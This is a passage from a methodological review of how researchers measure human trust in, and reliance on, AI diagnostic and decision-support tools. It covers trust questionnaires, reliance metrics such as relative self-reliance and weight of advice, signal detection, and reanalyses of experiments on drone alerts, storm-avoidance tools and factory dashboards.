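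The better test is to have people fill in the scale about a particular system and see which answers correlate. Spain, Bustamante and Bliss did this in 2008 and found two factors, one for the trust items and one for the distrust items. Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann found much the same in 2023 with an AI that valued houses, although their AI always behaved well.

Scharowski and colleagues then ran a much larger, preregistered experiment. They showed 1,485 online participants interactions with a trustworthy or untrustworthy AI, either an automated vehicle or a chatbot. They analysed the ratings with confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a proposed grouping of items reproduces the correlations between answers. The single dimension that Jian and colleagues proposed fitted poorly. Only the version with separate trust and distrust factors reached acceptable quality.

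McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in their first study and checked them in their second. Two measures of fit, the CFI (0.96) and the TLI (0.95), roughly met the usual standard of 0.95. A third, the RMSEA, was 0.09, but a good fit requires a value below 0.06. The two factors therefore described the answers reasonably well. The wariness item belonged partly to both factors in the first study but fitted better with distrust in the second. The overlap makes some sense, since a careful operator can be wary of a tool they think highly of.

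Despite the two factors, McGrath and colleagues consider the total score sound because alpha is so high. This is a weak argument. For items with equal variance, alpha depends only on the number of items, $k$, and their average correlation, $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Suppose the trust items correlate at 0.8 with each other, as do the distrust items, but a trust item and a (reversed) distrust item correlate at only 0.3. Of the 66 pairs of items, 31 are within a group and 35 are across groups, so the average correlation is about 0.53 and alpha for the 12 items is 0.93. The scale would look almost as consistent as it did in McGrath and colleagues' studies, even though it was measuring two weakly related things.

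Scharowski and colleagues also make a theoretical case for two dimensions, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that distrust is more than missing trust. People who trust someone stop considering some of the bad outcomes and so take risks, while people who distrust someone dwell on the bad outcomes and protect themselves. On this view, an operator who has never used a tool has low trust and low distrust, while one who double-checks every diagnosis because the tool once nearly caused a shutdown has high distrust.

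The main alternative explanation is wording, because all five distrust items are negative statements and all seven trust items are positive. If some people answer negative statements differently, perhaps because they read quickly and miss the change of direction, the negative items will form their own factor whatever they are about. McGrath and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. The TPA scale has no statements such as "I have no confidence in the system", which are negative but express a lack of trust rather than an expectation of harm. If such statements grouped with the items on deception and suspicion, wording would be the more likely cause.

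Even so, it is sensible for now to report the two means. Both come from the same 12 answers, so operators have no extra questions to answer, and anyone who prefers the total can still calculate it. It would be premature, though, to claim that operators have two separate attitudes.

### The three-item short form

McGrath and colleagues shortened the scale using the answers from their first two studies. They chose the items on confidence, reliability and trust because these correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions to rely on the system. Across the different systems, each of the three correlated between 0.76 and 0.93 with the total of the other items. The familiarity item correlated only between 0.33 and 0.39, possibly because people can know a bad system very well.

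Two studies in October 2023 tested the short form on new participants, 182 in the study of performance and 180 in the study of integrity. Everyone read about the phone-plan assistant, and half filled in the short form and the other half the full scale.

| | Full scale | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| *Performance study* | | |
| Mean trust, worse / better version | 3.45 / 5.05 | 2.66 / 5.22 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.95 | 0.97 |
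| Variance in intentions explained by all predictors | 80% | 85% |
| Part added by the trust score | 27 points | 23 points |
| *Integrity study* | | |
| Mean trust, worse / better version | 3.19 / 4.79 | 2.92 / 5.30 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Variance in intentions explained by all predictors | 76% | 88% |
| Part added by the trust score | 19 points | 37 points |

The short form separated the two versions at least as well as the full scale, and it detected the hidden sponsorship although none of its items is about honesty. It also predicted intentions, which is less surprising because the items were chosen partly for their close relationship with intentions. Testing the short form on new participants at least rules out the possibility that the items only looked good by chance in the first two samples.

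An alpha of 0.97 from three items is almost too high. By the formula above, it implies an average correlation between items of about 0.92, so people were giving nearly the same answer three times. A single question might measure trust almost as well, and McGrath and colleagues say they will test one. The short form also has no distrust items, so it can't distinguish the newcomer from the veteran in the earlier example. Because nobody filled in both forms, the studies do not show how closely one person's two scores would agree.

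### Scores that are too favourable

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the TPA scale itself skews people's answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, so the bias could affect much published work.

Part of the problem may lie in the scoring. An operator who answers "not at all" to all 12 statements scores 3.5, because reverse scoring turns each of the five distrust answers into a 7. An operator could give these answers carefully if they think the tool is useless but have no reason to call it deceptive or dangerous.

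McGrath and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The incompetent phone-plan assistant scored 3.45 on the full scale but 2.66 on the short form, which has no distrust items to reverse. The assistant that hid its sponsorship really was underhanded, and its two scores were much closer, at 3.19 and 2.92. With about 45 people in each group, though, this difference between the assistants could be due to chance.

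An AI diagnostic tool that names the wrong valve is like the incompetent assistant. A total score of 4.5 is therefore poor evidence that operators trust such a tool, even though it is above the midpoint of the scale. Comparing two versions of a tool is safer because the bias affects both scores, unless they are so close to the maximum of 7 that there is no room for a difference. Measurement invariance, or whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups of people, is a separate problem.

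### The main alternatives

Kohn and colleagues describe several other published questionnaires. Madsen and Gregor developed the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire in 2000 for intelligent decision aids, so it is the closest in purpose to a study of AI diagnosis. Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, from 2019, is in German and has an English translation. The Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is the shortest of the four. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is for robots, but respondents can skip any question that does not apply to the system.

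| Questionnaire | Items | Dimensions | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPA scale | 12 | Trust and distrust, or a single score | Separates good from bad AI and predicts reliance intentions; evidence favours two factors |
| TPA short form | 3 | Trust | Separates good from bad versions of one AI assistant and predicts reliance intentions |
| Human-Computer Trust | 25 | Understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment, faith | Madsen and Gregor checked the dimensions with a principal components analysis |
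| Körber's Trust in Automation | 19 | Include reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, developers' intentions, trust | Körber reported tests of reliability and validity, but no separate test of the factor structure |
| TOAST | 9 | Understanding, performance | Its developers tested the model's fit and compared scores with existing measures |
| MDMT | 16 | Performance, morality | Its developers link it to existing models of trust; its use for software needs its own check |

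The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) notes that Körber added two items after finishing his analysis, so his tests do not cover the whole questionnaire.

The alternatives are most useful for finding out why operators do or don't trust a tool. The TPA statements don't cover whether people understand how the system reaches its answers, which is often the main difficulty with AI. An operator with a middling TPA score might rate the same tool high on TOAST's performance items and low on its understanding items. That operator may need an explanation of each diagnosis more than a more accurate tool.

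Kohn and colleagues, however, see TOAST mainly as a measure of beliefs about trustworthiness, and its items can't replace asking about trust. The personal attachment items in Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire also seem out of place in a refinery, and its 25 items are a lot to answer at the end of a 12-hour shift.

### Questionnaires during control-room work

Operators can't rate 12 statements during an alarm flood, and freezing a simulator for them to do so gives them extra time to think about the fault. Kohn and colleagues say that because the full TPA scale is long, researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the end of the session.

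A reasonable plan for a simulator study is to use the short form after each fault and the full scale once at the end. The full scale includes the three short-form items, so the researcher can calculate a short-form score from the final questionnaire and compare it with the earlier ones. Comparing a three-item score with a 12-item total would be a mistake, because the two differed by 0.79 points for the same bad assistant in the performance study, and that difference could easily be mistaken for a real change in trust. Before the first fault, a few questions about propensity to trust machines make more sense.

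The timing of the short form also affects the score. A score given before operators learn the true cause of the fault reflects how convincing the diagnosis was, while one given afterwards also reflects whether it was right. Both are useful, but the researcher has to choose one timing and keep to it for every fault.

The statements should also name the diagnostic tool, because in a control room "the system" could mean the tool, the alarm display or the entire control system. Scharowski and colleagues warn that any change of wording can affect what a scale measures, and say researchers should recheck its quality afterwards. They cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaires they use, and say few recheck them. A proper recheck is impossible with a handful of operators, but naming the tool is still the smaller risk, because otherwise two operators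 could be rating different things.

Even three statements are too many for tracking changes in trust during a fault. Kohn and colleagues describe a method in which participants only indicate whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since their last response. An operator could do that by pressing one key. But the answers are relative. Three "down" responses might represent a fall from high to moderate trust for one operator and from moderate trust to almost none for another. The researcher therefore still needs ratings on a fixed scale before and after the fault.

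## Measuring reliance from decisions

Operators can overrule a diagnostic tool they rate highly or follow one they distrust, so researchers measure reliance by comparing a person's first answer, the system's advice and the person's final decision. A recent experiment on drone security recorded all three and also measured trust with a questionnaire.

### Checking alerts about drones

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check alerts from a system that looks for cyberattacks in a drone's network traffic and flight data. The task resembles fault diagnosis because software turns many readings into one verdict and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Unlike control-room operators, the participants reviewed the alerts after the event, so the situation could not worsen while they decided.

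The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but Nguyen and colleagues do not mention any experience with drones. They divided the participants evenly into three groups. One group saw only the system's verdict, another also had a dashboard of charts explaining it, and the last could ask questions of a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

All participants checked the same 20 alerts, which the researchers had picked by hand so that the system was right on 14 and wrong on six. The researchers also included confident verdicts that were wrong and low-confidence verdicts that were right, so that confidence did not predict accuracy. This stopped participants from accepting every confident verdict. Participants made one decision before using the interface and another afterwards. At the end they filled in three subscales of the Trust in Automation questionnaire, but Nguyen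 and colleagues do not say which three.

### Agreement, switching and what they hide

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and listed the measures that researchers had used. The simplest is the *agreement rate*:

$$\text{agreement rate}=\frac{\text{final decisions that match the advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

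A high agreement rate may only mean that the person and the system tend to reach the same answer. The *switch rate* leaves out the cases where they agreed from the start:

$$\text{switch rate}=\frac{\text{first answers changed to match the advice}}{\text{first answers that differed from the advice}}$$

Both rates ignore whether the advice was right. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take this into account. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right, and *relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong:

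$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected}}{\text{wrong first answers when the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{right first answers when the AI was wrong}}$$

Suppose operator A diagnoses 100 simulated faults, first alone and then with a tool's advice. On 60 of them, her first answer matches the tool's, and both are right on 50 of those. On another 30, she is wrong and the tool is right. She corrects 21 of these answers, so her relative AI reliance is 0.70. On the last 10, she is right and the tool is wrong. She keeps 4 of these answers, so her relative self-reliance is 0.40.

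Operators B and C work through the same faults and start with the same first answers. They also switch to the tool's answer 27 times, as A does:

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Switch rate | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Relative AI reliance | 21 of 30 (0.70) | 25 of 30 (0.83) | 18 of 30 (0.60) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 10 (0.40) | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 1 of 10 (0.10) |
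| Correct final diagnoses | 75 | 83 | 69 |

Each operator diagnosed 60 faults correctly without the tool, and the tool alone diagnosed 80. The advice helped all three operators, but only B did better than the tool alone. A researcher who had only the agreement or switch rates would think the three used the tool equally well.

The sum of the two relative measures shows how well someone can tell when to switch to the tool's answer. Someone who accepted the tool's answer at random in 70 per cent of disagreements would on average have a relative AI reliance of 0.70 and a relative self-reliance of 0.30, which add up to 1. The sum would be the same at any other rate of random acceptance. A's sum is 1.10, so she is barely better than chance at telling when to switch. B's is 1.63. C's is 0.70, because he is more likely to accept the tool's answer when it is wrong than when it is right.

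Researchers also calculate over-reliance in several ways, which can make the same operator look careful or careless. An over-reliance figure therefore means little unless the researcher says what it is a percentage of. The tool was wrong on 20 faults, and A's final answer matched its answer on 16 of them, or 80 per cent. But she had reached ten of those wrong answers by herself. If the researcher counts only the ten faults she first diagnosed correctly, she followed wrong advice on six, or 60 per cent. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides those six by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15 per cent.

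These differences reflect a wider disagreement about how to measure reliance. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review compared only the AI's advice with the final decision, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which also uses the person's answer before seeing the advice. The remaining two followed Cabitza and colleagues, who sort all the combinations of first answer, advice and final decision by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

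None of these measures captures someone moving part of the way towards the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

An operator might think there is a 30 per cent chance that a feed valve has stuck open, see the tool give 85 per cent, and settle on 60. The weight of advice is the operator's shift of 30 points divided by the initial gap of 55, or about 0.55. A value of 0 means the operator ignored the tool, and 1 means the operator adopted its figure. The measure is undefined if the operator and the tool agree from the start. It also shows only how far the advice moved the operator, so a high value can reflect reliance on a wrong diagnosis.

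### What people did with the alerts

In the drone experiment, participants who had explanations agreed with the system more often than those who saw only its verdict, but they were also worse at resisting its errors:

| Group average | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switch rate | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
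| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Trust | – | 4.20 | 4.23 |

The system was right on 70 per cent of the alerts, so someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70. The chatbot group scored only 0.71, despite receiving explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the system's verdicts easier to accept and left people less inclined to check the evidence. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The chatbot and dashboard groups differ in self-reliance by 0.18. With 19 people in each group and such varied scores, that is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The difference between the chatbot group and the group without explanations is more convincing, at 0.46.

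The published significance tests don't settle the matter, because they compare all three groups at once and because the test statistics for the four reliance measures look several times too large for 57 people. For relative self-reliance, Nguyen and colleagues report a statistic of 38.26, but a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives about 10, which would still be significant. For relative AI reliance, they report 11.01, but the same calculation gives about 1.4, which would not be significant. The fall in self-reliance is therefore probably real, but the improvement in correcting wrong answers may not be.

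The averages also look odd, because the two relative measures add up to less than 1 in all three groups and to only 0.59 in the chatbot group. Taken literally, this means the chatbot users were much more likely to accept the system's verdict when it was wrong than when it was right. That may be true, since the researchers chose the errors and made some of them look confident. But the agreement and switch rates imply that a typical participant initially disagreed with the system on only about five to eight alerts, and only some of those count towards relative self-reliance. Some participants may have had no relevant alerts. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain how they scored these participants, and giving them a zero would have lowered the averages.

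The dashboard and chatbot groups differed in average self-reliance but hardly in trust. If the difference in self-reliance is real, the questionnaire did not detect it. Nguyen and colleagues did not report a correlation between trust and reliance, so it is unclear whether the individuals who trusted the system more also relied on it more.

### Alarms and silence

The participants in the drone experiment always had a verdict to accept or reject, but operators also have to decide what to do when a tool shows nothing. Research on alarms therefore measures *compliance* separately from reliance in its narrow sense. According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers usually calculate compliance as the share of alarms or recommendations that people follow, and narrow reliance as the share of alert-free occasions when people leave the system alone.

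If an operator acts on 36 of the 40 fault messages her tool displays in a month, her compliance is 0.90. If she also searches the sensor readings for faults in 120 of the 200 hours when the tool displays no fault messages, her narrow reliance is 0.40. A single trust score would hide that she believes the messages but doesn't trust the tool to report every fault.

Her behaviour may be entirely sensible, depending on how the tool's designers set its alarm threshold. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines pick out signals from noise, separates two properties of a detector. *Sensitivity* is how well it distinguishes faults from normal running, and *response bias* is how readily it raises an alarm. If $H$ is the share of faults that set off the alarm and $F$ is the share of normal periods that do so, then

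$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity, $c$ is response bias, and $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A negative $c$ means that the detector leans towards raising the alarm.

A detector that catches 90 per cent of faults but also sounds in 30 per cent of normal periods has a sensitivity of 1.81 and a bias of −0.38. If engineers raise the threshold, it might catch 70 per cent of faults and sound in 10 per cent of normal periods. Its sensitivity would still be 1.81, but its bias would be +0.38. At the lower threshold, silence is good evidence that there is no fault, so an operator can reasonably rely on it. At the higher threshold, silence is weaker evidence of that, but an alarm is stronger evidence of a fault. Operators who comply more readily with alarms after the change may have noticed this,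 without trusting the detector more overall.

Low compliance can also be reasonable when faults are rare. If one period in 100 has a fault, only about 3 per cent of alarms are genuine at the lower threshold and about 7 per cent at the higher one.

The same formulas can describe how an operator responds to advice when the tool disagrees with her. Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, so $H$ is relative AI reliance and $F$ is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Operator A has a sensitivity of 0.27 and a bias of −0.39, which means she leans towards the tool but can hardly tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Operator B has a sensitivity of 1.81 and almost no bias.

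A general rise in trust should make people accept more advice of both kinds, which would mainly change their bias. Looking at the relevant sensor readings should increase their sensitivity. But a person with only a few disagreements may score 0 or 100 per cent on one of the two measures, which makes $z$ infinite. Researchers then have to adjust the scores or pool data from several people, and either choice affects the result.

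### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong occasions

Signal detection theory does not show how much each weakness costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's results with those of an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

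$$\gamma=\Pr\left[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's answer and $y^{H}$ is the person's. $\gamma$ is the same as the switch rate if people always choose one of the two answers. People over-rely on the AI if $\gamma$ is higher than the ideal decision-maker's level, and under-rely if it is lower.

Operator A disagreed with the tool on 40 faults. Suppose 28 of these were valve faults, where the tool was right 26 times and A twice, and the other 12 were sensor faults, where the tool was right four times and A eight times. A would do best to follow the tool on valve faults and their own judgement on sensor faults.

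| Policy | Expected number correct out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Always keep A's first answer | 10 |
| Always follow the tool | 30 |
| Follow the tool on valve faults only | 34 |
| Make the best use of 27 switches | 33.1 |
| What A did | 25 |

The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the better of the two fixed policies, which here means always following the tool. The benchmark, $R$, is the best policy that uses all the information. The difference between them, $\Delta$, is what a combination of operator and tool could gain, in this case four diagnoses. Guo and colleagues then ask how well someone could do with the same reliance level as the real person, and call the answer $R^m$. With $B$ for the person's actual result, the losses are

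$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{\Delta},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{\Delta}$$

A's reliance loss is about 0.2 and her discrimination loss about 2.0, so about 90 per cent of her shortfall comes from following the tool on the wrong occasions. Her reliance level of 0.675 is slightly below the ideal of 0.70, so by this definition she under-relies on the tool, although she gave up six of her ten right answers when the tool was wrong. She needs to learn that the tool is bad at sensors, because training that only made her more sceptical would probably lead her to make fewer correct diagnoses.

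Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants did rely on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either that or the loss from over-reliance.

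The same method can show that an experiment was unlikely to find any benefit from teamwork. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at the task. Guo and colleagues calculated that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. A simulator study will have the same problem if the diagnostic tool outperforms operators on every type of fault, because nearly every decision to overrule the tool will look like a mistake.

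The benchmark is harder to estimate in a real study than in this example. When every case is unique, a researcher can easily set a benchmark that no one could reach without hindsight, and so overestimate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used such an upper limit for their main results, but reached the same conclusions with a lower benchmark that grouped similar cases together.

Their approach can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others. In a plant, closing a valve unnecessarily may waste an hour's production, while leaving it open may start a fire. An operator who closes the valve whenever the tool recommends it could then be relying on the tool appropriately even if it is usually wrong. Someone has to choose the weights, though, and that choice partly determines which operators count as over-reliant.

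### What people say they would do

An agreement rate can't be calculated for systems that give no advice to accept or reject. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for analysing factory data. The dashboard displayed machine signals, alarms and maintenance records without recommending anything, so they measured reliance intention instead.

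Their 134 participants were managers in manufacturing and related industries. The researchers assigned each of them to one interface and gave them three tasks of increasing difficulty. After each task, participants rated from "unlikely" to "likely" whether they would make a later decision based solely on the information from the interface. They also answered two items on whether they would do so after getting a colleague's second opinion, and after checking with another analytical tool. The researchers adapted all three items from work by Ajzen, whose framework Lee and See also used.

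The two groups did not clearly differ in their willingness to rely on the interface alone (p = 0.44) or after a second opinion (p = 0.38). The chatbot group was more willing to rely on the information after checking it with another tool (p = 0.009). Figliè and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because their main measure was the item about relying on the interface alone. The result would remain statistically significant after a simple correction for testing three items, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who would use the chatbot's answer after checking it might think highly of the chatbot, or might think nobody should use it unchecked.

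The experiment also shows why it is useful to ask about checking separately. When people are asked "Would you follow this advice?", they have to imagine the circumstances themselves. One operator may picture a quiet afternoon with time to send someone outside, while another may picture an alarm flood.

Intention to rely on a system is a poor substitute for behaviour when behaviour can be measured. Figliè and colleagues recorded how accurately and quickly the managers worked, but not whether they accepted wrong answers from the chatbot. They also did not use a trust scale, so their data cannot show whether intentions followed trust. Trust scores predicted intentions well in McGrath and colleagues' studies of the TPA scale, but participants did not have to act on their answers.

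### How closely trust and reliance go together

The relationship between trust ratings and use is much weaker when people both rate a system and use it. In Jieun Lee's replication of the pasteuriser experiment, the correlation between trust and time in automatic control was 0.31. Kohn and colleagues write that self-reported trust and trusting behaviour are correlated and both respond to changes in a system's reliability, but do not match well. Raees and Papangelis go further and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Their review supports this claim mainly by argument, because it counts and classifies measures without pooling correlations.

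If trust makes people more willing to accept advice, it should raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. People who trust a system more will then correct more of their own mistakes but also adopt more of the system's. Whether their decisions improve depends on how often the system is right. A study could therefore find that, in the same people, trust correlates positively with agreement, negatively with relative self-reliance, and not at all with accuracy.

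A weak correlation can also be a product of poor measurement. If $\rho$ is the true correlation between trust and reliance, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the researcher can expect to observe

$$r=\rho\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5. A trust scale might have a reliability of 0.9, but a self-reliance score based on two or three wrong diagnoses per person might have a reliability of only 0.4. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3. Researchers who report weak correlations should therefore state how many decisions each person's reliance score is based on. They can also check the score's reliability by calculating it separately for odd-numbered and even-numbered faults and comparing the results.

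The correlation between trust and reliance will also be weak if operators barely differ in how much they rely on the tool, as when the tool is so good that all of them follow it on nearly every fault.

A correlation between trust and reliance across operators does not show whether an individual operator relies on the tool more after her trust rises. A company that wants to know whether improving its operators' trust will change what they do therefore needs to measure each operator's trust and reliance repeatedly. Even then, the measurements do not show whether trust caused any change in reliance.

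### Why control rooms are difficult

Most of these measures come from experiments that are very different from control-room work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. An average of 309 people took part, each making quick, successive decisions about things such as hotel reviews, loans and bird species. Researchers in such studies know the right answers and can choose how many recommendations are wrong.

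Faults are rare in a working plant. Operator A had to diagnose 100 faults to get ten where she was right and the tool was wrong. If her unit had one fault a week worth diagnosing, this would take almost two years, and longer because other shifts would diagnose some of them. The result would still be imprecise. Keeping four of the ten right answers gives a relative self-reliance of 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.74. The engineers would probably also have updated the tool during that time.

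The plant's records also lack the operator's first judgement. They may show that the tool displayed "feed valve stuck open" at 6:12 and that the operator closed the valve at 6:14, but she may have already decided to close it at 6:10. Without her first answer, nobody can calculate the switch rate, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance or Guo and colleagues' reliance level. The records may not even show whether the diagnosis was right, because closing the valve can solve the problem before anyone finds out what caused it. Reliance on the tool's silence is even harder to measure, because a log of operators' actions does not show how often they considered intervening and decided against it.

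Researchers could ask operators for a diagnosis before showing them the tool's, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. But asking first changes how people use advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports, in a summary of earlier studies, that people who answer first are less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. Radiologists who answered first also made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were 65 per cent more likely to revise their answers, although their accuracy was no different. People who see the advice first decide faster and feel more confident. A study that asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate how often operators would follow wrong diagnoses in normal work, when the tool's answer appears on the screen without their being asked for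 their own.

Asking operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's also takes time they may not have. Delaying a correct diagnosis this way would be dangerous during an alarm flood, so the method should be used in a simulator.

Researchers can instead record whether operators check a diagnosis before acting on it, which Kohn and colleagues treat as a sign of distrust. This measure doesn't require an initial answer from the operator, and a control system can log when an operator opens the relevant trend display. However, people check less when checking takes more time or effort, and some experimenters deliberately make it more burdensome, for example by adding a 30-second delay. In a plant, sending someone outside to check takes far more effort than clicking. Researchers should therefore compare checking rates only where the checks take similar effort.

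Another option is to estimate the missing first answers from a different group of people. In a simulator, one group can diagnose a fault without the tool while another diagnoses the same fault after seeing a wrong diagnosis from the tool. Suppose 70 per cent of the unaided operators find the right cause, but only 35 per cent of those given the wrong advice do. If the advice never led anyone to the right answer by accident, about half of the operators who would have been right on their own were misled, which implies a relative self-reliance of about 0.50 for the group. This method does not require operators to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's. But the estimate describes the group, not individual operators, and it assumes that both groups would have done equally well without the tool.

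## Comparing trust between groups of people

A company with two versions of a diagnostic tool may want to know which one its operators would trust more. The simplest test is to give each version to a different group of operators and compare the groups' average trust scores. One group's average could be higher because operators trusted its version more, but also because the group was more trusting from the start, its sceptics dropped out, or its members understood the questions differently.

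### Trust in more and less accurate tools

Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, found a difference that is fairly easy to interpret. They asked 324 Georgia Tech students to judge from weather radar images whether simulated flight paths would stay clear of storms for the next 45 minutes. One group saw only the radar, while three others also saw a tool's estimate of the chance that a path would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather. Those three groups had to decide how much weight to give the estimate, as an operator would with a diagnosis marked "85 per cent".

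The researchers assigned the students to groups at random, and the three tools differed only in accuracy. The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the route ran into bad weather and 0 otherwise. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a tool that always gave 50 per cent would score 0.25. The most accurate tool scored 0.04, the same as a tool that always gave 80 per cent for dangerous routes and 20 per cent for safe ones. The moderately accurate tool scored 0.09, which is equivalent to giving 70 and 30 per cent. The baseline tool, which matched current forecasting, scored 0.17, which is equivalent to roughly 59 and 41 per cent.

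Nobody told the students how good their tool was. They made 20 practice decisions with feedback and 40 more in the main test, then filled in the TPA scale.

| | Radar only | Baseline tool | Moderate tool | Most accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the tool | – | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Brier score of participants' confidence ratings | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Mean trust | 4.16 | 4.02 | 4.57 | 4.58 |
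| Standard deviation of trust | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Participants | 73 | 81 | 88 | 82 |
| Participants without a trust score (estimated) | 3–5 | 0–2 | 10–11 | 11–12 |

The test of whether average trust differed between the four groups gave F(3,293) = 6.52, with a p-value of 0.0001. F compares the variation between group averages with the variation among people in the same group, and would be about 1 if the type of support made no difference. The 3 is the number of groups minus one, and the 293 is the number of people with trust scores (297) minus the number of groups. The type of support accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance in trust, calculated as 3 × 6.52 / (3 × 6.52 + 293) = 0.06.

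With four groups there are six possible pairs to compare, so Parmar and Thomas lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.008. Only two pairs passed. Trust was higher with the moderate tool than with the baseline tool, and higher with the most accurate tool than with the baseline tool (both p = 0.003). Dividing a difference by the typical standard deviation gives the effect size, $d$:

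$$d=\frac{4.57-4.02}{\sqrt{(0.93^2+0.91^2)/2}}=\frac{0.55}{0.92}\approx 0.60$$

An effect of this size means that a randomly chosen user of the moderate tool would have a higher trust score than a randomly chosen user of the baseline tool about 66 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.9 standard deviations, but even its upper end is well below the differences of 1.5 or more that McGrath and colleagues got from written descriptions of good and bad AI.

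The most accurate tool had less than half the Brier score of the moderate one, and its users made better judgements, but trust was practically the same in both groups. The radar-only group had no tool to rate, so its average of 4.16 presumably describes trust in the radar display. The lower average of 4.02 in the next column therefore doesn't show that a mediocre tool reduces trust.

### People missing from the averages

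Twenty-seven students, only 8 per cent, never filled in the trust scale because they failed to click the link to it. It still matters which groups they were in. Random assignment makes groups similar on average at the start, but if different sorts of people drop out of each group, those who remain may no longer be comparable.

Parmar and Thomas do not report the losses by group, so the table gives estimates based on the standard errors they report for the skewness and kurtosis of the trust scores. These standard errors depend only on the number of scores. The groups using the two better tools lost about 13 per cent of their users, and the other two groups lost about 3 per cent. If the missing users were mostly people who distrusted the better tools, the average trust scores for those tools are too high.

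The missing scores from 11 users of the moderate tool could have made the difference look bigger than it was, but they probably did not create it. The other users of that tool, about 77 people, averaged 4.57. If the missing users had all given the lowest possible score of 1, the whole group would have averaged 4.12, still slightly above the baseline tool's 4.02. Halving the difference would have required the missing users to average about 2.4, more than two standard deviations below the average for the rest of their group.

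Skipped questions were a bigger problem. Only 46 to 69 per cent of participants answered each of the five distrust items, compared with 81 to 91 per cent for the trust items, so many total scores must be averages of fewer than 12 answers. Parmar and Thomas suspect that the distrust items did not suit a tool that only displays probabilities. When they repeated the analysis with the trust items alone, the baseline tool averaged 4.07 and the moderate tool 4.70, again a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

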